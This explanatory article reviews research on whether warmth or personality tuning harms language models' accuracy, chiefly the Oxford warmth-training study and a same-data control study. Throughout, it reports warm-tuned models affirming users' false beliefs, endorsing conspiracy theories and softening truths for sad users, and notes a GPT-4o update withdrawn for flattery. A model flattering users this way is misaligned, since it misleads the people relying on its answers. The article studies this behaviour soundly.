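# Does Tuning a Language Model's Personality Damage Its Other Abilities?

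## What personality tuning is and what it may damage

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. Part of that training concerns how the assistant communicates, including how friendly or reserved it sounds, how much it jokes, and how long its answers are. Personality tuning is training that aims to change these traits. Companies tend to call it character training or persona training.

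Companies also tend to treat manner as separate from competence. OpenAI lets ChatGPT's users pick a style such as Friendly, Efficient or Cynical, and tells them that the choice does not change what ChatGPT can do. It says the same of finer controls, including a warmth menu, on its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Researchers disagree about whether style can be changed without affecting competence. The question matters in practice, since OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its model GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because the new version flattered people. Lambert (2025) writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in September 2026, that the core trade-offs of character training are still unknown.

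### How developers make an assistant

Developers start from a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows one that is given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and calendar trivia. Post-training is all the training that turns such a model into an assistant.

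Changing a model's tone without changing the content of its answers is harder than it sounds. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold. A neutral answer would be: "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act only on bacteria. Most colds clear up in seven to ten days." A warm model might say: "Oh no, colds are miserable! Antibiotics won't help, I'm afraid, because they only work on bacteria and colds come from viruses. But you'll be over it in a week or so." A terse model might say: "No. Colds are viral." All three answers get the main point right, but the terse one leaves out the recovery time, and the warm one promises this user a recovery time that the neutral one gives only for most colds.

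The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. At each position in the answer, training raises the probability of the token that comes next. If x is the user's message and y is the example answer, SFT minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where the sum is over the tokens of the answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete recipe from Amazon for post-training an open model. The recipe uses about nine million examples for SFT.

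A model learns a personality from the wording of its training examples. If thousands of them open with sympathy, the model learns to open with sympathy on any subject. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tuned models on only 1,617 conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies to be warmer and told it to keep the facts unchanged. The rewriting prompt, printed in full in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included instructions to use contractions and an inclusive "we", but also to reassure users and validate their feelings.

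Experiments on this scale mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of retraining the whole network. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting Ibrahim and colleagues chose for their open models, the two thin matrices together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. This reduces the computing resources needed for training, but the change in behaviour may not be similarly small.

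SFT gives a model only answers to copy. Preference training uses two answers to each prompt, with the better one marked. One way to use these pairs is to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. Training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

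The next step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without a constraint, this can move the assistant far from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the standard form, which maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence of the tuned model from a fixed reference copy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

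If the people who compare answers prefer the warm reply about colds to the terse one, the reward model learns to give warm replies higher scores, even if nobody planned it. Developers can also reward a personality on purpose. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that OpenAI used a separate reward signal for a ChatGPT personality called Nerdy. Commercial systems combine many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among others. The relative weights of these signals determine which answer earns the higher reward when the likeable one is not the correct one.

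Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. DPO minimises −log σ(β[log p(w)/p₀(w) − log p(l)/p₀(l)]), where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, p and p₀ are the probabilities under the model being trained and the starting model, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

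In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) described each character in about ten first-person statements and had a larger model answer prompts in that character. They then trained a small model with DPO, using those answers as the preferred ones and the small model's own ordinary answers as the rejected ones. A round of SFT followed, on texts in which the new character describes itself or talks to itself. One weakness is that the two answers in a pair come from different models, so they may differ in more than personality, and DPO will teach the small model any consistent difference between them.

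RL can also use rewards that a program checks, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. The Amazon recipe starts with SFT, followed by RL on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of tool use, and finally RL on preferences. Chang and colleagues point out that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. Adjusting the model's tone in a late stage therefore changes parameters that it also uses for arithmetic.

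Finally, a developer can set a personality in the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation at run time. The system prompt for Nerdy described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the developer can remove it in a minute.

### Personality and role-play

An AI assistant that answers a question about antibiotics warmly is showing personality, while one that answers as Florence Nightingale is role-playing. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish the two by identity. In role-play the model takes on the identity of a particular person or a job such as tutor or therapist, whereas after persona training it remains a general AI assistant that communicates differently. They define warmth, the trait at the centre of the dispute, as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, which does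 not depend on whether the answers are right.

Maiya and colleagues care more about depth. They contrast superficial role-play, which a user may be able to break by telling the model to stop, with a character that has become the model's default. They also want training to change a model's manner without changing the content of its answers, so that a sarcastic model and a gentle one both refuse to help someone buy steroids. Manner and content are harder to separate for two of their eleven personas, a sycophantic assistant that always agrees and an impulsive one that jumps to conclusions, because a loss of accuracy would be part of the intended personality.

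### The abilities at risk

Factual accuracy means giving true answers to factual questions. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, includes one about the North African country where Yves Saint Laurent was born (Algeria). Reasoning means working from given facts to a conclusion. A common test is school arithmetic like that in the benchmark GSM8K. For example, if thirty pupils need two pencils each and pencils come in packs of twelve, how many packs should the teacher buy?

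Instruction following means meeting the explicit demands of a request, such as explaining photosynthesis in under forty words and without commas. Benchmarks such as IFEval and IFBench, both of which Chang and colleagues use, test demands that a program can check. A change of tone can directly harm performance, since a sympathetic opening leaves fewer of the forty words for the explanation.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Measuring it takes many questions. A researcher might ask a model when the Eiffel Tower opened, have it attach a probability to its answer, and repeat this with a thousand other questions. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be right. The two studies that define the dispute provide little evidence about calibration. None of the eleven datasets in the test suite of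 *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) measures it, and neither do the four main tests of Ibrahim and colleagues.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of what is true or useful. Ibrahim and colleagues test for it by adding a wrong belief to an ordinary question. For example, the user asks for the capital of France and says it is probably London. They also ask the question without the remark, which distinguishes a model that gives in to the user from one that never knew the answer.

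### Lost abilities and changed choices

Suppose that after being tuned for warmth, the model tells the user with the cold that antibiotics are well worth trying. The training may have damaged whatever in the weights connected colds with viruses, in which case the model has lost an ability and can't give the right answer however the question is asked. Or the connection may be intact, and only the model's choice of answer has changed, because it is now less likely to disappoint someone hoping for antibiotics but can still give the right answer.

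To tell whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its choice of answer, a researcher can repeat the question with a plain system prompt, remove any hint of the answer the user wants, or ask a hundred times to see whether the right answer still appears. The boundary between the two is not sharp. A model that answers correctly in three samples out of a hundred has the knowledge in some sense, but a user who asks once will probably not see it. The remedies also differ. A better prompt or some training on polite disagreement might reverse a changed choice, while a lost ability probably requires training on the lost material again.

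There is some reason to expect light tuning to change a model's choices. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view of post-training, in which the base model already has most of the ability and post-training draws it out. He thinks this view probably holds only for lighter recipes, not for the heavy RL behind the leading models. Tuning a personality on a few thousand examples is about as light as recipes get. However, this argument about what is likely does not replace a measurement.

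A multiple-choice test can entirely miss a change in what a model chooses to tell users. The model only has to pick a letter from options that include the right answer, so it can't offer a comforting half-truth or leave out the awkward part. The question also usually involves nobody to console or contradict. A tuned model could pick "virus" as the cause of an illness on every exam and still tell a hopeful user to try antibiotics.

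The two main studies differ on this point even where they both use MedQA, a dataset of medical exam questions. Ibrahim and colleagues reworded the questions so that an anonymous fifteen-year-old patient became the user's brother, and had the models reply in free text. Shi and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format and counted exact matches. MedQA scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

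Answer format doesn't fully determine whether personality can affect a benchmark score, though. GSM8K accepts free text, but the final answer is a number, so tone has little effect on the score. A forced-choice question can measure flattery if it includes someone to flatter, as the 900 sycophancy items in Shi and colleagues' suite do.

### Four candidate causes

The warm tone itself may reduce accuracy. In the human writing that models learn from, warm wording often goes with softening the truth and avoiding disagreement, and Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained to use the wording also learns these habits. If they are right, training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style should leave accuracy roughly unchanged.

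Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the retraining itself. Training on new examples changes the model's weights, and when those examples differ from the tasks the model is later tested on (a distribution shift), skills that the examples don't exercise can decay. If they are right, a same-data control, which is trained on the same conversations without the change of tone, should lose about as much ability as the warm model.

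The reward signal may be another cause, because RL teaches a model to do whatever scores well, and people who rate answers may give higher scores for agreement as well as charm. Any reward that favors pleasing people could have this effect, even if the developer never meant to change the model's personality.

A style instruction can also interfere with the task. For example, a model told to be brief may skip the written steps it needs to calculate a sum correctly. This requires no training, and deleting the instruction should fix it.

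Several of these may well operate at once in a commercial model, and no single kind of evidence covers them all. Training experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because the researchers control what differs between two models, but they mostly use light fine-tuning, and a company's many-stage pipeline may behave differently. Experiments with system prompts, or with steering, which alters a model's internal activations at run time, leave the weights fixed. Any loss they find therefore cannot be forgetting, but they don't show what training would have done. Studies of forgetting measure the general effects of retraining, usually with no change of personality involved, so they can show that retraining is a plausible cause of a loss but not that it caused a particular one. Studies of reward models show which answers score well, but not whether an assistant learns to exploit that, which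 takes a further experiment. Developers' accounts describe products in actual use, but each release mixes many changes. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that a June 2026 update made the model "more fun to talk to" and also improved its handling of multiple requirements and constraints. Comparing the model before and after that update could not show whether the change in tone had helped or harmed its other abilities.

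## Training five models to be warmer: the Oxford experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute trained five existing assistants to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. They tried to change only the tone. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

### How they made the warm models

The training text came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and donated. After filtering out unsuitable material, the researchers used simple word-matching rules to sort the conversations into six kinds: refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical questions, advice and everything else. They drew equally from all six, which gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They included refusals because a training set without them might have taught the models to stop refusing harmful requests.

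GPT-4o rewrote each reply as if the user's "closest and most supportive friend" were speaking. It had to keep facts, code and equations unchanged, add little length and avoid emojis. The researchers then compared only fifty of the rewrites with the originals. If 3% of the rewrites (about 110 replies) had distorted the content, this check would have had roughly a one in five chance of missing all of them.

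A bigger difficulty is that the experiment's version of warmth included an instruction to reassure users and validate their feelings, as well as friendly wording. A model trained to validate users' feelings may also validate their claims. Training a model to use friendly wording with less validation might not have that effect.

The five models were Llama-8b and Llama-70b from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. A number followed by "b" gives the model's size in billions of parameters. The developers had already post-trained all five, so the warmth training modified finished assistants.

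Ibrahim and colleagues trained the four open models using LoRA with a rank of 8 and a scaling constant, alpha, of 16. LoRA multiplies the product of the added matrices by alpha divided by rank, so each layer computed with W + 2BA. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was 0.00001. Dropout was 0.1, so training ignored a random tenth of the inputs to the added matrices at each step, a common guard against memorising the examples. Each update used sixteen examples of at most 1,024 tokens each. If one conversation counts as one example, a full pass through the data took about a hundred updates.

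GPT-4o's weights are not public, so the researchers trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They reported that the service adjusts all the parameters instead of using LoRA. The service does not show the learning rate, and customers can change it only through a multiplier, which the researchers set to 0.25.

To measure warmth they used a metric called SocioT Warmth, which relies on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 calculates how probable a reply would be after a phrase such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". The score is in essence

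log P(reply | warm opening) − log P(reply | cold opening).

The warm openings name a friend, lover, mentor or idol, and the cold ones name a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. The researchers scored each model's answers to 1,500 prompts outside the training set, and human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

Training ran for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Warmth rose steeply over the first two and then levelled off, so the researchers used the version from the second epoch for every model. Because they chose it by its warmth scores, they are unlikely to have picked a point where accuracy happened to be poor. Using an early version also limited the general decline in ability that long fine-tuning can cause.

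### What the warm models got wrong

The main tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, MedQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception), and all 125 from MASK Disinformation (Disinfo), which asks about conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text.

Each question came in eighteen versions, covering nine contexts with and without a false belief from the user. In one context, the user disclosed nothing about themselves or the situation. In the others, they disclosed an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger), a relationship to the model (closeness, deference or superiority), or whether the stakes were high or low. In a typical sad version, the user says that nothing is going right lately, mentions having discussed the subject with friends, and asks the question. In the version with a false belief, the user also gives the wrong answer they told those friends.

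GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The grading prompt, printed in Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint, was lenient, counting an answer as correct if any part of it matched the correct one. On a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with one human rater 90% of the time and with the other 86%, while the two humans agreed with each other 96% of the time. The leniency probably helped the warm models, because it might have let noncommittal answers pass. For example, in the press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner show a warm model answering a question about whether the Apollo landings were real by saying that some people believe they were and others have doubts.

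Warmth training raised error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. To estimate the overall effect, Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a wrong answer as a sum of separate effects for warmth training, the test and the model. The coefficient for warmth training was 0.4266, which means that it raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 53% (e^0.4266 ≈ 1.53). The probability of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

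The average covers very different models. The preprint breaks the results down by model, shown here as the rise in errors in percentage points, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
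| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, Llama-8b's error rate hardly changed, while Mistral-Small's rose from 17% to 32%. Every model got worse in every column, which supports the researchers' claim that the decline is general, but its size clearly varies by model.

Sadness had the largest effect of any disclosure, widening the average gap between warm and original models from 7.43 points to 11.9. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference, and when users expressed admiration for the model the gap shrank to 5.24. But the sadness result comes from the two Llama models and Qwen-32b. For Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the gap was smaller with a sad user than with a plain question, so warmth training does not reliably make models vulnerable to users' sadness.

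When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The false belief accounts for only about 3.4 points of that gap, because the same regression puts the gap at 7.6 points when the user stated no belief. The researchers' figure of "about 40%" more affirmation of false beliefs expresses the whole 11-point gap in relative terms, so it includes errors that have little to do with sycophancy.

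Some of the wrong answers suggest that the models still had the relevant knowledge. When asked which war without American participation had the most casualties, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it, so it had not forgotten this fact. One example proves little about the other errors, and the researchers did not separate errors caused by lost knowledge from those caused by poor choices.

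### From 7 points to "30% less accurate"

The abstract in *Nature* gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points". On plain questions, every average across the five models is below 10 points, although Mistral-Small's increase was 15.1. The range matches the worse combinations of model and setting. In the preprint's breakdown, about a third of the combinations show a rise of 10 points or more, most of them for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The largest rise is 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b with a sad user who holds a false belief.

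In the press release, Rocher and colleagues reported percentage points as percentages, writing that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate" and make "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, 30% more mistakes would bring it to 26%, whereas 30 percentage points more would bring it to 50%. In relative terms, mistakes rose by about 60% on average across the four tests, because the original models made few to begin with. Accuracy on plain questions, averaged over the five models, fell from about 81% to 75%, a relative fall of 8%.

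Journalists repeated the confusion. In *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* (2026), an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, Dolan reported an overall increase of 10 to 30 points, then gave the four specific results, all below 10. For a user asking an ordinary question, 7 points is the better summary. The higher figures apply to particular models, mostly when the user is upset, mistaken or both.

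### What the checks rule out

Warmth training could have lowered accuracy simply by damaging the models' general abilities. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tested the warm and original versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and on GSM8K. They report similar scores except for Llama-8b, which fell by 8.6 points on MMLU. The preprint's figures also show a smaller MMLU drop for GPT-4o, from 84.3% to 82.2%, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. No model moved by more than 3 points on GSM8K.

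These results make a general collapse of knowledge or arithmetic very unlikely in the four larger models, but they are a poor guide to the errors in conversation. Mistral-Small, which lost the most on plain questions, had the same MMLU score before and after training. Llama-8b lost the most on MMLU and almost nothing on plain questions. With only five models, this mismatch could be chance, but a developer who relied on MMLU would have released Mistral-Small and worried about Llama-8b.

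The researchers also tested the models on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, to see whether training had weakened their safeguards. Refusal rates changed by less than 2 percentage points in every model. The warm models had therefore not become generally compliant, and weakened safeguards do not explain why they endorsed conspiracy theories.

Refusals of ordinary questions did change, though. The original Llama-70b declined 633 of its 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version only 50. The scoring left refusals out, except on Disinfo, where they counted as correct. If the original model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, leaving them out made it look more accurate than it was, by at most about 4.5 points on the medical test. This effect doesn't help explain Mistral-Small's losses, because the warm Mistral-Small refused slightly more medical prompts than the original.

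Response length was another possible cause, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to include the correct fact. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters and the original models' averaged 877. Across all the answers, each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference should account for about half a point. When the researchers added length to the regression, the effect of warmth fell from 7.43 points to 6.99, which rules out length as the main cause. Warm answers may still contain less information than original answers of the same length, because they use some of their characters for sympathy, and controlling for length would not correct for this.

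The most important check was cold fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning on ShareGPT was itself the problem, the cold models should have got worse too, but their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

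The cold control also answers the worry that GPT-4o introduced factual errors when it rewrote the replies. According to the preprint, the cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual errors in the warm replies would mostly have carried over. The cold models showed no sign of them.

The control doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Suppose retraining on these conversations changes a model's errors by R, warmth by W and coldness by C, and that these effects simply add up. The warm model's errors then change by R + W and the cold model's by R + C, so the difference between them is W − C, which doesn't depend on R. The cold result shows that R is small only if C is close to zero. It seems not to be for Llama-70b, since cold training raised its accuracy on plain questions by 7 points. A cold style may have offset some harm from retraining, which is why Shi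 and colleagues trained on the conversations in their original tone instead. Ibrahim and colleagues go too far in concluding that the control rules out the training process and the data as causes, even though they acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker than that from the two open models. The warm and cold runs had identical settings for Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, but for GPT-4o the researchers set the learning-rate multiplier to 0.25 in the warm run and 0.1 in the cold run, because cold training was prone to abrupt drops and instability at higher rates. A fair comparison would have used 0.25 for both, since a lower learning rate generally does less damage to what a model already knows and may partly explain why the cold GPT-4o kept its accuracy.

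The study had no cold version of Mistral-Small, which lost 15 points on plain questions, or of Llama-8b, whose MMLU score dropped. Damage from retraining is most plausible in these two models, but the study does not separate it from the effect of tone.

In a last check the researchers asked for warmth through a system prompt, without any training, and found smaller and less consistent losses.

### Why warmth might cost accuracy

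Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. First, they hypothesize that a model trained on warm wording also learns the white lies and softened truths that go with it in human writing. Second, if the people who compared answers during preference training tended to reward warmth over correctness, the models had already learned to put harmony first, and the warmth training strengthened that habit. Giving the same warmth training to models that had never been through preference training could separate the two explanations. If those models lost as much accuracy, the raters' preferences could not be the cause.

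Both explanations fit the results for false beliefs and sad users well, but they fit the TriviaQA results less well. Someone who asks where a fashion designer was born has stated no opinion and needs no comforting, yet errors on TriviaQA questions rose by 4.9 points. The first explanation might also account for this increase, since chat between friends is probably less accurate than an encyclopedia. But the increase is also roughly what one would expect if the retraining itself had done some harm.

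Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since published evidence on the second explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. The largest exception was in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. When users there made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23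 percentage points.

These findings weaken the idea that raters generally reward flattery. They don't refute the second explanation, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement, not warmth, and an answer can be kind without agreeing. And no one outside the companies knows exactly which human judgments were used to train the commercial models.

### How far the result extends

Ibrahim and colleagues say that their method could understate the problem, because companion apps may train on more intimate conversations than ShareGPT contains, and many of their users want advice on questions with no verifiable answer. It could also overstate the problem, because large developers have more elaborate training that may balance warmth against accuracy, and people may seldom combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. The researchers also note that other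 definitions of warmth and sycophancy might give different results, and they do not claim that every way of making a model warm would do the same damage.

The researchers made more cautious claims in the *Nature* paper than in the preprint. The preprint's title stated that warmth training makes language models "less reliable", and the researchers described their estimates as a probable lower bound. The *Nature* title states that warmth training "can reduce accuracy", and the researchers removed the claim about a lower bound. Ibrahim told Dolan that she does not think the lesson is "warmth is bad". She wants users to know that warmth doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, and she wants developers to train personality more deliberately.

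One proposal in the article is to train on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Another is to reward warmth and accuracy together. The researchers tried neither, so their experiment shows how training for warmth affects a model when nothing is done to protect its accuracy. They think many makers of companion apps train their models in roughly this way.

Another limit is that all five models date from 2024, and none of them works through a problem at length before answering, as leading assistants now do. The study can't show whether that extra reasoning would catch the errors or only produce better arguments for what the user hoped to hear.

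## Same-data controls: is it the tone or the retraining?

When *Nature* published the warmth experiment, the University of Oxford (2026) summed up one finding as "Warmth itself is the cause". This claim rested on the cold models, whose tone had also changed. Shi and colleagues, at Sofia University and the University of British Columbia, tested the effect of retraining alone by training models on conversations in their original wording. They concluded that the main cause is distribution shift, the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

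### Three versions of the same conversations

Like the Oxford team, Shi and colleagues started from ShareGPT and sorted its conversations into the same six kinds of request. They took 2,667 of each kind because advice, the rarest, had only that many. After discarding 132 with no user messages or no assistant messages, they had 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the Oxford team used.

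They made three training sets from these conversations. The no-tone set keeps ChatGPT's original replies. The warm set replaces every reply with a rewrite in Oxford's caring-friend style. The adaptive set matches the tone to the request: direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when the user has made a mistake, professional for refusals and for medical, legal or financial matters, and warm for personal troubles.

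They then used LoRA with identical settings to train three open models on each set: Llama-3.1-8B (Oxford's Llama-8b), Qwen3-8B, and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. The last two can write out long reasoning before answering, which none of the Oxford models did.

The eleven tests contain 6,716 items. Besides GSM8K, TriviaQA, MedQA, TruthfulQA and MASK, they include LogiQA (logic puzzles), HumanEval (164 short programming tasks), Medical-o1 (medical problems with written answers), BeaverTails (prompts that may draw out harmful replies) and 900 questions on sycophancy. In the eleventh, CounselBench, GPT-4o rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. Warm training raised Llama's score from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek's from 3.55 to 4.49. Qwen3's score started at 3.95 and hardly changed with warm training, but its no-tone version fell to 3.04.

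### Splitting the loss in two

The no-tone model makes it possible to split the total change in a score:

warm − original = (no-tone − original) + (warm − no-tone)

Comparing the no-tone model with the original shows the effect of retraining on these conversations, and comparing the warm model with the no-tone model shows the effect of rewriting the replies warmly. On GSM8K, for example, the original DeepSeek scored 82%, the no-tone version 55% and the warm version 59%. Retraining lowered the score by 27 points, and warm rewriting raised it by 4. Without the no-tone model, a researcher would have seen only a 23-point drop and might have blamed warmth for all of it.

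The same calculation gives very different answers elsewhere. The scores here are percentages, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model and test | Original | No-tone | Warm | Effect of retraining | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 82 | 55 | 59 | −27 | +4 |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 | −14 | +9 |
| Qwen3, HumanEval | 76 | 63 | 63 | −13 | 0 |
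| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 | −5 | −4 |
| Qwen3, GSM8K | 83 | 84 | 80 | +1 | −4 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 39 | 25 | 41 | −14 | +16 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 | −2 | −4 |
| Llama, BeaverTails | 81 | 84 | 79 | +3 | −5 |

Warmth lowered Llama's and Qwen3's TriviaQA scores by 4 points each, close to the 4.9-point rise in errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since Shi and colleagues required an exact match and a chatty model may phrase a correct answer differently.

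Averaged over the three models and the ten tests other than CounselBench, retraining lowered scores by 5.5 points and warmth raised them by 1.7. Most of that gain came from MASK and GSM8K. Without those two tests, retraining lowered scores by 4.8 points and warmth made almost no difference (a gain of 0.4). These averages support the claim that retraining caused most of the damage in this experiment.

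A difference of a few points between two scores means little, though. With 500 questions, sampling alone gives that difference a standard error of about 3 points. MASK has only 125 items, so its standard error is about 6 points. The largest MASK results are too big to be explained by chance. General damage from retraining doesn't explain them either, because no-tone training lowered DeepSeek's score from 68% to 42% but raised Qwen3's from 31% to 63%.

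The way a test is run can also affect scores as much as the training does. The original DeepSeek scored 63% on HumanEval in the main results, but 78% on the same 164 tasks in a later experiment by the same researchers. That 15-point difference is larger than most of the effects in dispute.

### What the no-tone models imitate

ChatGPT wrote the no-tone replies in 2023 or earlier, so they are not a neutral baseline. A newer model that imitates them may learn the older model's mistakes and habits along with its tone. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a related danger, that training a model on new facts can make it forget facts it already knows. The no-tone result therefore measures the harm from retraining on these particular replies, and retraining on better ones might do much less.

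The warm and adaptive models were trained on rewritten answers, which may be better than the originals. If GPT-4o did the rewriting, as it did in the Oxford study, it could have tidied explanations or corrected errors. Better answers would then hide some of the damage from warmth. Consistent with this, the adaptive models scored an average of 3.9 points higher than the no-tone models, or 1.7 points higher without MASK.

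Comparing the warm models with the adaptive ones is fairer in this respect, because both were trained on rewrites of the same replies. The warm models scored 2.3 points lower on average, but only 0.8 points lower without MASK, so uniform warmth seems to have lowered scores slightly, mostly on that one short test. Even this comparison doesn't isolate tone, because a firm rewrite that corrects a user's mistake also differs from a warm one in substance.

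Rewriting an answer to change its tone can also make it less accurate. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make medical replies more empathetic. Modest editing preserved over 90% of the factual content. Asking for extreme empathy nearly doubled the content and lowered factual precision by 13 points, because much of the added material had no basis in the original.

Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve every fact and add little, so that it wouldn't invent material while rewriting replies. Shi and colleagues print a different warmth prompt, which Ibrahim's team wrote as a system prompt, and it contains neither instruction. If Shi's team used it for the rewriting, their warm replies may contain more invented material than those of Ibrahim's team. That would make warmth look worse than it is, so it can't explain why Shi's warm models did comparatively well.

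### Lower scores without lost knowledge

DeepSeek may have lost 27 points on GSM8K because it skipped its working, rather than because it forgot arithmetic. ChatGPT's old replies lack the long reasoning that DeepSeek normally writes, so training on them may have taught DeepSeek to leave it out. The test prompt asks for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, with a bare number in the answer field. A model that goes straight to the number will make more mistakes than one that writes out its working. The original Llama scored only 39% on this test, but 65% when Shi and colleagues gave it a long prompt about warmth, so 39% was not the limit of its ability.

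Other fine-tuning experiments show how large such effects can be. In *InstructReplay* (2026), three models trained on 9,600 short question–answer pairs lost an average of 35 points on four tests that require written answers, but never more than 3 on MMLU. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, the share of answers that the scoring program could not read rose from 6% to 45%. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, all twelve fine-tuned versions lost about 3 points on commonsense questions. That loss came from how the test elicited the answers, not from forgetting.

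These results may explain why the two warmth studies disagree about arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues prompted their models to reason step by step on GSM8K and found little change. Shi and colleagues found large losses with a prompt that may discourage step-by-step reasoning. Such a loss still matters to a customer whose software expects only a number, but a better prompt might fix it.

### Training on the subjects of the tests

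If distribution shift causes the damage, training on material that resembles the tests should do less harm. Shi and colleagues tested this with 4,803 examples from ten datasets, including 900 problems from GSM8K's training set, 500 each from LogiQA, MedQA and Medical-o1, and 800 mental-health conversations. GPT-4o answered every prompt twice, once in a uniformly warm tone and once in a tone chosen for the subject.

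Excluding CounselBench and MASK, the warm models lost an average of 0.5 points, compared with 4.9 after warm training on ShareGPT. DeepSeek's GSM8K score stayed at 82%.

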